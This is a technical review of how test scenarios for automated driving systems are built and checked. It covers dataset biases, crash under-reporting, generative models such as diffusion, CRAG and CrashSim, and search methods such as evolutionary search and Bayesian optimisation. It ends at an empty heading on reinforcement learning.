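Researchers usually record traffic where it is interesting and easy to film. For *VRUD*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) flew a drone over two sites in an "urban village", a dense and loosely regulated neighbourhood in Shenzhen, China. They recorded four hours of traffic, all during the morning and evening peaks. Pedestrians, cyclists and riders of motorcycles and tricycles made up about 85% of the tracks. The dataset is a good source of difficult encounters between cars and pedestrians, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur across Shenzhen, or even at the same sites at midday.

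The size of the error depends on how much the traffic varies. Suppose that a driverless taxi operates 18 hours a day, and that pedestrians step out in front of cars 20 times an hour during the four peak hours and five times an hour during the other 14. The average over the ODD is (4 × 20 + 14 × 5) / 18 = 8.3 times an hour. A peak-only recording gives 20, which is 2.4 times too high. A team that recorded some traffic in both periods could correct this by weighting each period by its share of operating hours, but a team with no off-peak recordings would have no off-peak rate to weight.

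The sensor can also affect which traffic is recorded. The radar in Texas missed more vehicles in congestion, so a scenario library built from its tracks would underrepresent slow, dense traffic even if the radar ran all day.

Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Research Advances in Learning-Based Generative Methods for Interactive Scenarios of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared 47 public datasets and listed only 26 as containing the tracks of interacting road users. They report that rare interactions are scarce in the data, partly because the recordings were often made to check that a function worked. A team recording for that purpose has little reason to seek out unusual roads.

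### Crashes that nobody reports

Crash records are the only source here that consists of real collisions, but the threshold for recording a crash varies. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) notes that most benchmarks for human drivers suffer from under-reporting and inconsistent definitions of a crash. In the United States, companies running ADSs must report even crashes so minor that most drivers would not call the police, whereas the national sample of human crashes contains only those the police recorded.

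Differences in crash reporting can reverse a comparison between human drivers and an automated driving system (ADS). Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles but the police record only half of those crashes, while an ADS crashes three times per million miles and its operator reports every crash. The ADS would appear to crash 50% more often than human drivers, although it actually crashes 25% less often.

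*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) tries to make crash records from automated vehicles and human drivers comparable. It sorts the operators' written descriptions into the federal crash types, applies a strict and a loose definition of what the police would have recorded, and restricts both sets of records to the same period and kind of driving. It then compares the mix of crash types, which is possible even when operators do not publish their mileage. This comparison cannot show whether their vehicles crash more or less often than people do.

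Under-reporting also affects which scenarios engineers build. If there are 500 crashes at junctions and 1,000 low-speed rear-end crashes, and the police record 90% of the first type but only 40% of the second, the records will show 450 junction crashes and 400 rear-end crashes. A team that chose its tests from these counts would treat junction crashes as more common.

### Change over time and between countries

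Traffic and the automated vehicles in it change after a dataset is recorded. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) checked Waymo's public motion data against their own helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix. The video dates from January 2023, while Waymo's dataset has contained the same 103,354 clips since 2021.

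When a queue began to move, the taxis in Phoenix set off about two seconds after the car in front, sooner than in any of Waymo's clips. Their stops behind other cars and their lane changes also differed from those in the dataset, which underrepresented short headways and sharp braking. The team corrected for measurement error in its own video, but its samples were small, with seven intervals, 38 stops and 13 lane changes. The statistical significance is probably overstated too, because the test for stops treats 29,450 pairs of recordings as independent when they all involve the same 38 stops.

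Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of newer software, different streets and different sensors. Waymo's processing also smooths each track using both earlier and later frames, which could make sharp braking look gentler. For building scenarios, the surrounding human drivers matter more than the taxis, and the evidence about them is mixed. The intervals between human drivers did not differ significantly from those in Phoenix, but they were longer than in an earlier study of three American intersections (2.9 s against 2.3 s for the second car in the queue).

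The mix of road users differs between countries. Wang and colleagues compare their recordings from Shenzhen with inD, a drone dataset from German intersections. The German dataset has no category for motorcycles or tricycles, while motorcycles alone make up 27% of the tracks in Shenzhen. A scenario library built from inD would therefore lack the motorcycle encounters that are common in Shenzhen, even if its car data matched well.

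However, country is only a rough guide to whether data will transfer. The German recordings contain about 1,360 road users per hour, the Chinese intersection in SIND 1,893 and the Shenzhen sites 3,222. In traffic volume, SIND is closer to the German dataset than to the other Chinese one. A developer may need new recordings for a new district of the same city as much as for a new country.

### Why larger datasets still contain few dangerous events

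More data of the same kind reduces the random error in an average but not the bias. If each measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the standard error of the mean is 0.15 m after 100 cut-ins and 0.015 m after 10,000. If shadows also make every gap measure 0.3 m too short, that bias remains in the mean however many cut-ins are recorded. The confidence interval narrows around the biased mean, so with 10,000 cut-ins it is very unlikely to include the true value.

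Dangerous events are scarce even in unbiased data. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Waymo's 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each total 574 hours. At 25 mph they would cover about 14,000 miles, so an event that occurs once in a million miles would have about a 1 in 70 chance of appearing in them. The chance may be higher, because Waymo selected the clips for interactions between road users, but that selection also makes them unsuitable for measuring exposure.

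A count of k independent events has a relative uncertainty of roughly 1/√k, so measuring an event's rate to within about 10% takes 100 occurrences. For an event that happens once per million miles, that requires about 100 million miles of driving. Dividing the events into finer types leaves fewer of each. Suppose a library has 1,000 hard cut-ins, and 5% of them happened on wet roads at night. If 4% of those 50 involved a motorcycle, only two remain for fitting a distribution.

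Rarity also makes it harder to train models on the data. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections over many samples. In Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint of the same paper, ordinary driving contributes corrections that average to zero, so it adds noise but no information about safety. If a fraction ρ of the samples is safety-critical and ordinary samples are as noisy as critical ones, the variance from using all the samples is at least 1/ρ times the variance from using only the critical ones. With one critical sample in a million, it is at least a million times as high.

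Training only on critical samples would avoid this, but someone first has to identify them. Liu and Feng point out that a model needs near misses, in which the vehicle avoided the crash, as well as crashes. Near misses are the cases that measurement error can most easily make look like ordinary driving.

### Checks a reviewer can run

A simple first check is whether the recorded movements are physically possible. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) treats accelerations outside −8 to 5 m/s² and changes in acceleration faster than 15 m/s³ as anomalies. Timing is just as simple to check. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) discarded 22.8% of the tracks in the first Argoverse dataset for timing faults, but almost none in Argoverse 2 or Waymo's data.

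Such limits cannot detect a smooth track in the wrong place. *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (Coifman and Li, 2022) gives the example of a 1 m error in a 100 m track, which is hard to notice but enough to spoil the speed and acceleration. The limits can also remove real emergencies, since a driver braking hard on a dry road may exceed 8 m/s². A reviewer should look at the rejected tracks before deleting them.

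**Re-measurement** compares the recordings with measurements from a more accurate sensor. *Highly accurate digital traffic recording as a basis for future mobility research* (2021) describes a test vehicle whose satellite and inertial equipment locates it to within 2 cm, which provides an excellent reference for that one vehicle. Checking the surrounding traffic with the test vehicle's own sensors is less accurate, because errors in measuring its movement add to errors in detecting the traffic.

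A drone can check every vehicle in view, but it is less accurate for faster vehicles. *High-Precision Digital Traffic Recording with Multi-LiDAR Infrastructure Sensor Setups* (2020) reports an error of 13.5 to 36.5 cm for its drone reference, for vehicles travelling at up to 23 km/h. About 16 cm of the upper figure comes from imperfect synchronisation, equivalent to a timing error of 0.025 s. At 30 m/s, the same timing error would shift a car's measured position by 0.75 m. A second measurement also cannot reveal an error that both sensors share, or show whether the team recorded the right places.

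**Held-out regions** test whether the data apply elsewhere. The reviewer estimates exposures and parameter distributions from some cities and uses them to predict another. If three cities give 3.6 cut-ins per hour, 100 hours in a fourth should contain about 360. Chance would typically move this count by about 19, or somewhat more because cut-ins cluster in busy hours. A count of 450 would be strong evidence that the rate does not carry over. Holding out the most recent months similarly tests for change over time. Neither test can detect a fault common to all the recordings. If every city was recorded in dry daylight, the predictions may match the held-out data perfectly and still be wrong for a rainy night.

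**Crash statistics** come from outside the recording team, so the reviewer can use them as a separate check on the library. The reviewer compares the types of conflict in the library with the types of crash on the same roads, after matching the period, area and reporting threshold. A large mismatch, such as many pedestrian crashes at night but no night recordings, suggests a gap in the library. Agreement is weaker evidence that the library is accurate, because two errors can cancel. If the library contains half the true number of hard cut-ins and the team assumes that each is twice as likely to end in a crash, the predicted number of crashes will still match the statistics. The comparison also cannot reveal errors in scenarios that rarely lead to reported crashes.

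A record of origin for each scenario lets a team find every scenario affected by an error like the scale error in NGSIM and recalculate the distributions. The record should include the place, date, time, weather, sensor, tracking software version, any smoothing or filtering, and the reason for selecting the clip. It cannot prove that its own entries are correct, and it doesn't cover situations that no sensor captured.

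## Generating new scenarios with learned models

Even accurate recordings contain few hard cut-ins, and a fleet collects more very slowly. Engineers therefore use models to generate scenarios that nobody recorded. The models described here learn from recorded traffic, crash records or text and produce road users' movements on a map. In some, the simulated traffic also reacts to the tested vehicle as it drives. Search methods, which use earlier results to choose the next test, and models that generate camera or lidar data raise separate problems.

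A single generated near-crash can reveal a fault, but estimating the crash rate also requires knowing how often such situations occur in real traffic. Only some generators preserve that information.

### Sampling parameters from a fitted distribution

The simplest generator keeps the logical scenario and draws new values for its parameters. An engineer fits a probability distribution to the gaps and closing speeds in the scenario library, draws a new pair from it and runs the resulting test case.

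Suppose that both quantities are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The median gap is 25 m, the median closing speed is 4 m/s, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Required braking is then also lognormal, with a median of 4² / (2 × 25) = 0.32 m/s² and a log-scale variance of

4 × 0.5² + 0.5² − 4ρ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 − ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms. Drivers who pull out much more slowly than the traffic behind them may leave a longer gap, which would make ρ positive. If ρ is 0.5, about 0.5% of cut-ins require braking harder than 3 m/s². An engineer who samples the gap and the speed independently gets 2.3%, almost five times as many. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, point out a similar weakness between vehicles: statistical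 models of traffic typically assume that road users act independently, so the simulated drivers barely react to one another.

The tail of the distribution is also sensitive to small errors in the fit. With ρ at 0.5, one cut-in in 10,000 requires more than 8 m/s². If the engineer overestimates both standard deviations by 10%, the figure rises to 3.6 in 10,000. A standard deviation estimated from 50 cut-ins has a standard error of about 10%, so errors of this size are likely for any rare type of cut-in.

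Some teams set the ranges by hand. For example, *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) replaces a base speed of 10 m/s with a range of 8 to 12 m/s. This is a good way to try many variants, but the results give no information about exposure. If an engineer sampled the cut-in evenly over gaps of 5 to 60 m and closing speeds of 0 to 15 m/s, 16% of the test cases would require braking at more than 3 m/s², over 30 times the share in the fitted distribution.

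### Predicting each road user's next move

Sampled parameters describe how a cut-in begins. A learned traffic model also generates what happens next, including whether the driver brakes after cutting in and how the cars behind react.

The model needs a map and a starting scene. Most systems take the map from a real place, but UMGen, described in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), generates the map together with the traffic. The starting scene can come from a recording or from a second model that places the vehicles. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) notes that most scene generators reproduce the distribution of real scenes, so, as with replayed recordings, the tested vehicle may hardly interact with other road users.

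From there the model works in short steps. It reads the map and everyone's recent movements, assigns probabilities to what each road user might do next, draws one option for each and moves them. The new positions become the input for the next step. The probability of a whole scenario is the product of the steps:

p(S₁, …, S_T | S₀, M) = p(S₁ | S₀, M) × p(S₂ | S₀, S₁, M) × … × p(S_T | S₀, …, S_(T−1), M)

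Here S_t is the state of all road users at step t and M is the map. A car in the neighbouring lane might have a 97% chance of staying there, a 2.9% chance of moving into a long gap and a 0.1% chance of cutting in closely. If these probabilities are right, close cut-ins appear as often in the simulation as on the road, so the tester can count them to estimate exposure. Getting the probabilities right is difficult, and testers usually need to calibrate the model against crash statistics first.

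Learned models commonly accumulate small mistakes, because each step starts from the model's own output. If a simulated car has a 0.1% chance of doing something impossible at each step, it has a 7.7% chance of doing so within 80 steps, or eight seconds at ten steps a second. Models also commonly lose rare behaviour. The predictor that Lu and colleagues used on motorway traffic keeps only the six most likely options for each vehicle, so it never generates a close cut-in that ranks seventh.

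### How a variational autoencoder generates a trajectory

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates a whole movement at once from a short list of random numbers. It consists of two neural networks, which engineers train together:

1. The encoder reads a recorded trajectory and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in a short code.
2. The computer draws the code at random from that distribution, as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise.
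3. The decoder tries to rebuild the trajectory from z.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the rebuilding error plus a penalty for codes that stray from a standard normal distribution.

For each number in the code, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Without it, the encoder could scatter the codes widely, and a code drawn from the gaps between them might decode into nonsense. The penalty therefore lets the engineer discard the encoder after training, draw z from a standard normal distribution and decode it into a new trajectory.

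The same penalty makes neighbouring codes overlap, and the decoder tends to average the trajectories that share a code. If half the drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the averaged trajectory runs straight into it, which none of the drivers did.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model can keep the two swerves apart because it builds the trajectory gradually. During training, the computer adds noise to a recorded trajectory, or to its compressed code z₀:

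z_k = √ᾱ_k × z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) × ε

As k increases, ᾱ_k falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so noise gradually replaces the recording. A network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy recording and the surrounding scene.

To generate a new trajectory, the computer starts with pure noise and reverses the process. Suppose the code is a single number whose true value is 2, ᾱ_k is 0.25 and the noise was 1, so z_k = 0.5 × 2 + 0.866 × 1 = 1.87. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the clean code is

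(1.87 − 0.866 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 2.17

The computer then mixes a smaller amount of the predicted noise back in. If the next ᾱ is 0.64, the result is 0.8 × 2.17 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.28, and the network makes a new prediction from that value. After enough steps, almost no noise remains. Different starting noise can lead to a left swerve or a right one. Repeating these steps makes diffusion slow. *RiskFlow* (2026) also reports that errors accumulate over the steps, and proposes a model that generates the scenario in one step.

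### What guidance does to probability

A diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic mostly generates ordinary traffic. Guidance pushes it towards near-crashes without retraining. The engineer writes a function J that is low when, for example, another car comes very close to the tested vehicle. At each guided step, the computer decodes the current estimate into trajectories, calculates J and shifts the estimate slightly in the direction that would lower J.

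In an idealised form, guidance changes the model's probability p(x) for a scenario x into

q(x) = p(x) × e^(−sJ(x)) / Z

where s is the strength of the guidance and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table below shows the effect on three kinds of cut-in when s is 10.

| Cut-in | Share before guidance | Cost J | e^(−10J) | Share after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 | 0.000045 | 21% |
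| Hard | 0.99% | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 32% |
| Near-crash | 0.01% | 0 | 1 | 47% |

Guidance has made near-crashes about 4,700 times as common. Yet each one may look natural, because guidance does not change the relative odds of two scenarios with the same guidance score. Someone watching the videos can judge whether a driver might behave that way, but not how rarely drivers do.

If the formula held exactly, a tester could count each near-crash as 1/4,700 of a case and recover the original rate. This correction is rarely available in practice because systems often guide only some of the steps, and many generate several candidates and keep the most suitable. Keeping the most dangerous of ten candidates would by itself raise a 1% chance of a near-crash to 9.6%. The original p(x) is also least reliable for near-crashes, since the model's training data contained so few of them.

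*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a trade-off in guiding generation: pursuing only dangerous outcomes can produce unrealistic driving, while strict realism constraints can make the scenarios less dangerous. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) instead learns a mapping from ordinary scenarios to the distribution of safety-critical ones, on the grounds that real drivers are not trying to cause crashes. This may produce more natural near-crashes, but the tester still needs another source to find out how common they are.

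### Turning text into executable scenarios

Crash reports describe events that driving datasets lack, but they are written for people. Large language models can translate these reports, along with engineers' requests, into files that a simulator can run. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found these models in use at every stage of the translation, from interpreting the request to writing the file.

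The safer designs give the model a small part of the work. In *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026), the model fills in a form with the place, road types, traffic density, vehicle mix and duration. Ordinary software then downloads the roads from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and adds traffic with SUMO, a rule-based simulator. Of 200 written requests, 193 became executable scenarios, compared with 144 for an older tool. The scenarios had 92–96% of the requested city, road and vehicle attributes. If a request names three attributes and each independently has a 94% chance of being right, only about 80% of requests would produce a scenario that runs and matches all three.

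Asking a model to write the whole program is riskier. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) asked 13 language models to turn 30 descriptions into code in Scenic, a language for describing scenarios. When the prompt included worked examples, 87% of the programs by OpenAI's GPT-4o compiled and 70% produced a simulation. With only the task description, none compiled. Eleven researchers rated the simulations from five of the models. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, at 52.8 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for the reference versions. Programs that failed to run lowered the scores.

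Qwen2.5Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, produced simulations more often (in 83% of cases), but the simulations often left out important elements or added new ones. The failure rates are probably out of date, because the newest of the 13 models date from 2025. A tester still has to compare the scenario with its source, however capable the model, because a program can run without errors and show the wrong crash.

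Crash reports also have gaps. In *TRACE*, Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) tried to rebuild 100 American crashes on maps of the actual sites, using a language model to estimate where each vehicle started. They could not simulate 35 of them: 17 because the software could not handle bridges or tunnels, ten because information was missing and eight because the location was inconsistent. Another 13 did not produce a collision, which left 52.

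The losses are not random, so the surviving set underrepresents places such as motorway interchanges. The matching criteria are also fairly loose. The simulated crash must happen within 5 m of the reported location, and the impact on each vehicle must be within two positions of the reported one on a 12-position clock face. A randomly chosen impact point would meet the second criterion for a given vehicle 42% of the time.

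Safa and colleagues used both the text and the sketch in each report. When checked against manually written descriptions of 50 crashes, their system got all the weather and road details right, and 97–98% of the road users' behaviour and traffic violations. Missing information in the reports is a larger problem than these errors. If a speed is missing, the software uses 10 m/s, and if the other vehicle's direction is missing, it sets it to the opposite direction because that is the most dangerous. Two cars at the default speed then approach each other at 20 m/s, when their closing speed would be zero if they were travelling in the same direction. The team generated 2,000 variants per scenario, and every variant of such a crash would be based on the same guess.

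### Measuring realism, diversity and controllability

**Realism** means that generated traffic resembles real traffic. The main public benchmark is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *ECoSim* (2026) describes how a model simulates 32 eight-second continuations of each recorded scene, with up to 128 road users. The score depends on how probable the recorded continuation is among the simulated ones. For example, if the real car's speed falls in a range that contains eight of the 32 simulated speeds, its estimated likelihood is 0.25. The benchmark repeats this for features such as acceleration, distance to other road users and position on the road, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the features and weights change every year, so scores from different years are not directly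 comparable.

A good benchmark score mainly shows that ordinary traffic looks right. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, which follows fixed rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, or 86.9% of the best learned model's score. The best model is therefore about 0.1 ahead. If one scene in 1,000 contained a hard cut-in, a model that scored zero on all of those scenes would lose at most 0.001. The benchmark also scores only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) separately measures how often any moving road user collides, leaves the road or breaks a traffic rule.

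**Diversity** means that the scenarios differ from one another in ways that matter. One measure is the effective number of types, e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and pᵢ is the share of type i. Salsabil and Elbaum rebuilt 52 crashes that fall into five collision categories, but 42 are either head-on or at an angle. The effective number is 3.5, so the set is about as varied as one with three or four equally common types. Engineers can compare the mix with real crashes using the total variation distance, the share of scenarios that would have to change type for the two mixes to match.

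**Controllability** is the share of outputs that match what the engineer asked for, and improving it can reduce realism. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses a training weight to set the balance between the two. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a realism score of 0.7145 on the 2025 benchmark for a controllable model, below the leading models, most of which are not controllable. The gap was concentrated in collisions and off-road driving, the features that matter most in a safety test.

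Many papers instead report how often the generated scenarios end in a collision, which is a poor measure on its own. If a car cuts in 5 m ahead with a closing speed of 15 m/s, the vehicle behind would have to brake at 22.5 m/s² to avoid it, which no ordinary car can do. A generator that repeated this cut-in would have a collision rate of 100%, but engineers would learn nothing about the ADS because a perfect driver would also crash. A useful report also gives the share of crashes that a competent driver could have avoided, how varied the crashes are, and whether they are of the requested type. Few reports do this consistently, and Zhou and colleagues found that every earlier review they examined identified the lack of standard measures as a problem.

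### CRAG: steering traffic towards a chosen type of crash

Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and listed poor performance on underrepresented data as a common limitation. Crashes are the clearest example of such data. To address this, Lu and colleagues published CRAG (Controllable Risk Agent Generation) in December 2025. It combines a traffic model trained on plentiful ordinary driving data with a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained only on crashes.

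The VAE takes seven numbers describing the two vehicles' relative position, heading and speeds at the moment of collision and compresses them to five. The compressed crashes form clear clusters by type. On average, the dominant type in each cluster accounted for 99% of its cases, compared with 58% when the team clustered the original seven numbers. To generate a left sideswipe, for example, CRAG predicts the traffic a short time ahead and picks the nearby vehicle closest to the left-sideswipe cluster. It then adjusts the traffic model's internal parameters in 30 small steps to bring that vehicle closer to the cluster.

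The crashes in the experiments are synthetic, despite the paper's title. For a one-way road, Lu and colleagues took vehicles recorded at different times in highD, the German motorway dataset, and placed them together so that they collided. For an intersection, they ran a traffic model until simulated road users crashed. Each set has 7,000 states for each of three crash types. The baseline uses the same traffic model without adjusting it, and at each step picks the vehicle and predicted movement most likely to cause the chosen crash. The team ran each method 1,000 times on the one-way road.

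| Target | Any collision, baseline | Any collision, CRAG | Target type, baseline | Target type, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, left sideswipe | 1.7% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| One-way, right sideswipe | 2.9% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| One-way, front impact | 4.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Intersection, left sideswipe | 5.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Intersection, right sideswipe | 4.6% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
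| Intersection, front impact | 5.6% | 19.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

CRAG worked well for sideswipes on the one-way road, where about three-quarters of its collisions were of the requested type. For front impacts there, it caused more collisions than the baseline but fewer of the requested type, only one in 13. At the intersection, the share of its collisions that were of the requested type was about half for right sideswipes, about a third for left sideswipes, and under a fifth for front impacts.

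The team also varied the formula that steers CRAG towards a right sideswipe. A simpler version raised the overall collision rate from 15.0% to 19.9% but lowered the rate of right sideswipes from 11.0% to 9.7%, so comparing overall collision rates alone would have favoured the formula that was worse at producing right sideswipes.

To check realism, the paper compares the vehicles' relative positions at impact with those in the crash data, and CRAG's are usually closer than the baseline's. But these data are the synthetic crashes used to train the VAE, and some of the samples are tiny. For example, a rate of 0.6% in 1,000 runs is only six front impacts. The experiments show that CRAG can steer traffic towards a chosen kind of collision, but not whether it can learn from real human crashes.

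### CrashSim: copying how human crashes develop

CrashSim, published in October 2026, uses recorded human crashes. Peng, Guo and colleagues argue in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) that many generated crashes are unrealistic because the other driver keeps accelerating into the tested vehicle. In real crashes, drivers usually notice the danger and brake, but too late.

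CrashSim starts from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 urban scenes lasting 20 seconds each. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, takes a top-down view of a scene as input and picks a vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the tested one. CrashSim then searches a library of crashes and near-crashes reconstructed from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, for a case that began similarly. It extracts six seconds of the driver's motion from that case as a series of distances and heading changes, and applies these to the chosen vehicle, starting from its current position.

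CrashSim uses this borrowed path to guide a diffusion model trained on nuScenes. Its cost function has five terms, which favor following the path, matching the times at which the original driver noticed the danger and reacted, creating a conflict, staying on the road and keeping to a plausible route. CrashSim generates several candidates and keeps the physically feasible one with the lowest cost.

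Peng and colleagues compared crashes generated by CrashSim and two baselines with real crashes. One baseline, Strive, searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder for collisions. The other, LD-scene, guides a diffusion model with loss functions written by a language model. The comparison covered how the crash developed, braking, reaction times, the point of impact and the mix of crash types. Vehicles from Strive and LD-scene mostly kept accelerating before impact, while CrashSim's tended to brake, as real drivers did. CrashSim's vehicles also left the road less often.

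The team then removed parts of CrashSim to see what each contributed. Emergency reactions took up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in crashes generated by the full system and 12% in those generated without the crash library, so the library closed half the gap with real crashes. The total variation distance from the real mix of crash types was 0.093 for the full system and 0.281 without the vision-language model.

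Some of this agreement between generated and real crashes is built into the method. The prompt for the vision-language model includes real crash-type statistics, so the similar mix of crash types partly reflects the prompt. The guidance also rewards matching the timing of a real driver's reactions, which the evaluation measures. An independent test would use crashes from another source and metrics that the guidance does not optimise.

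Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and ran five driving planners on it. On a scale normalised for each measure, the spread between the best and worst planner was 0.08 in the original scenes and 0.58 in nuCrash. nuCrash therefore shows differences between planners more clearly, but this does not show that the planners would rank the same way by crashes on the road. They built each crash around the vehicle's recorded path, but the planner under test replaces that path with its own and may avoid the crash simply by being somewhere else. For this reason, they name more reactive surrounding traffic as future work.

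The dataset also shows that guidance can completely remove information about exposure. The original 1,000 scenes total about 5.6 hours, so dividing the 4,000 events by that time would give about 720 crashes and near-crashes per hour, which does not reflect how often they occur in real driving.

### Choosing a generator

| Method | Suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a fitted distribution | Many variants of a known scenario, with known probabilities | Missing correlations, unreliable extremes |
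| Learned next-move model | Ordinary traffic in which road users interact | Errors accumulate, rare behaviour disappears |
| Variational autoencoder | Fast generation, grouping similar scenarios | Averages distinct manoeuvres into one nobody made |
| Diffusion without guidance | Varied and realistic movements of several road users | Slow, produces few near-crashes |
| Guided diffusion | Supplying near-crashes to find faults | Unknown frequency, implausible aggression |
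| Language model | Crash reports and written requests | Invented details, scenarios that run but are wrong |
| CRAG | Requesting a particular type of crash | Often produces another type |
| CrashSim | Crashes with human-like reactions | Depends on a small crash library, unknown frequency |

To find faults in how a system handles cut-ins, an engineer might start with guided diffusion and discard scenarios in which no driver could avoid a crash. A fitted distribution or an unguided traffic model would be better for estimating how often cut-ins cause crashes. The library entry for each generated scenario should record the model version, the random seed, the guidance objective and strength, and how many candidates the software discarded. Without this record, nobody can later work out how much more often the scenario was generated than it occurs on the road.

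## Searching for scenarios in which the vehicle fails

Unlike most of the generators described so far, a search learns from how the tested vehicle performs. The program proposes a test case, runs the ADS in simulation, scores the outcome and proposes another case that should produce a worse one. It repeats this loop until the computing budget runs out and saves every failure.

The score has to show how close the vehicle came to failing. If it recorded only whether the vehicle crashed, nearly all early tests would score the same and the program would have no direction to follow. For the cut-in, the smallest gap during the run works better. Suppose the ADS starts braking one second after the other car enters its lane, and brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of v, the gap shrinks by v metres before the vehicle brakes and by v²/12 metres afterwards. A search might go like this:

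20 m gap, 8 m/s: 20 − 8 − 5.3 = 6.7 m left

20 m gap, 10 m/s: 20 − 10 − 8.3 = 1.7 m left

18 m gap, 10 m/s: 18 − 10 − 8.3 = −0.3 m, a crash

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of test cases. In each generation it changes them at random, sometimes combines two of them, runs the results and keeps those with the worst scores. It needs only a score, so it works with any simulator and with parameters that have no natural order, such as the type of vehicle. However, it needs many runs, and random changes become less efficient as parameters are added. If only two parameters matter and each change alters one parameter, one change in five alters a parameter that matters when there are ten parameters, but only one in 50 does when there are 100.

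In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies of ADS testing with 21 practitioners at a carmaker. One of the methods, EpiTESTER, temporarily freezes the parameters that a neural network rates as unimportant. The practitioners found this highly useful. They also pointed out that even simple scenarios have a great many parameters, and they were unsure how most published search methods handle them.

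In *SafePlanner*, published in January 2026, Kim, Han and colleagues used an evolutionary search to test the planning software of Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source ADS. They read the code to find every possible change between driving situations, such as from following a lane to stopping at a sign. They found 80 and could test 30 of them. Combining those 30 with the behaviour of one other vehicle gave 712 starting scenarios. The search then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed.

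Its score was a weighted sum of the average distance to the other vehicle, the average distance from the lane centre and the average difference in heading from the lane. Averages can hide a near miss. A run with a gap of 30 m for nine seconds and 1 m for one second averages 27 m, which is higher than the average for a run with a steady gap of 10 m, although it came much closer to a crash.

In 20,635 tests, SafePlanner found 520 hazardous behaviours. The team sorted them into 156 groups and traced these to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At most 113 of the 520 were collisions. In the rest, the vehicle stopped and never moved off, missed its destination or failed to carry out an emergency stop or pull-over. One cause was a distance limit of 3.8 m for changing lanes, on a road where the lane centres were 3.88 m apart. In another case, the vehicle detected a stopped car about 20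 m ahead and needed only about 6.5 m to stop, but hit it because the software prioritised ride comfort over hard braking. The team patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

Kim and colleagues also compared SafePlanner with simpler versions, running each for nine hours. Random testing found four distinct bugs, 40% of SafePlanner's total, and nothing new after three hours. Removing either the evolutionary search or the systematic starting scenarios reduced the number of bugs found by 30%, so reading the code helped about as much as the search did. The counts are small, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

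### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that are slow or expensive. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap model that predicts the outcome of a test case without running the full simulation, to all the results so far. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives both a predicted score and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near cases the program has already run and large elsewhere. One common rule is to run the case with the lowest value of

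predicted smallest gap − 2 × standard deviation

Suppose the model predicts a gap of 2 m for case A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and 4 m for case B, with a standard deviation of 3 m. The rule gives 1 m for A and −2 m for B. The program therefore runs B, because its predicted gap is so uncertain that a crash is quite possible.

This can find a failure in tens or hundreds of runs, but it works best when the score changes smoothly. If the ADS switches from following to overtaking at a certain gap, the score may jump there, and the surrogate will smooth out the jump. As a rule of thumb, standard versions work up to about 20 parameters. Beyond that, the completed tests are usually too far apart to predict much about the cases between them. The time needed to fit the surrogate also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests take about 1,000 times as long.

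### Reinforcement learning

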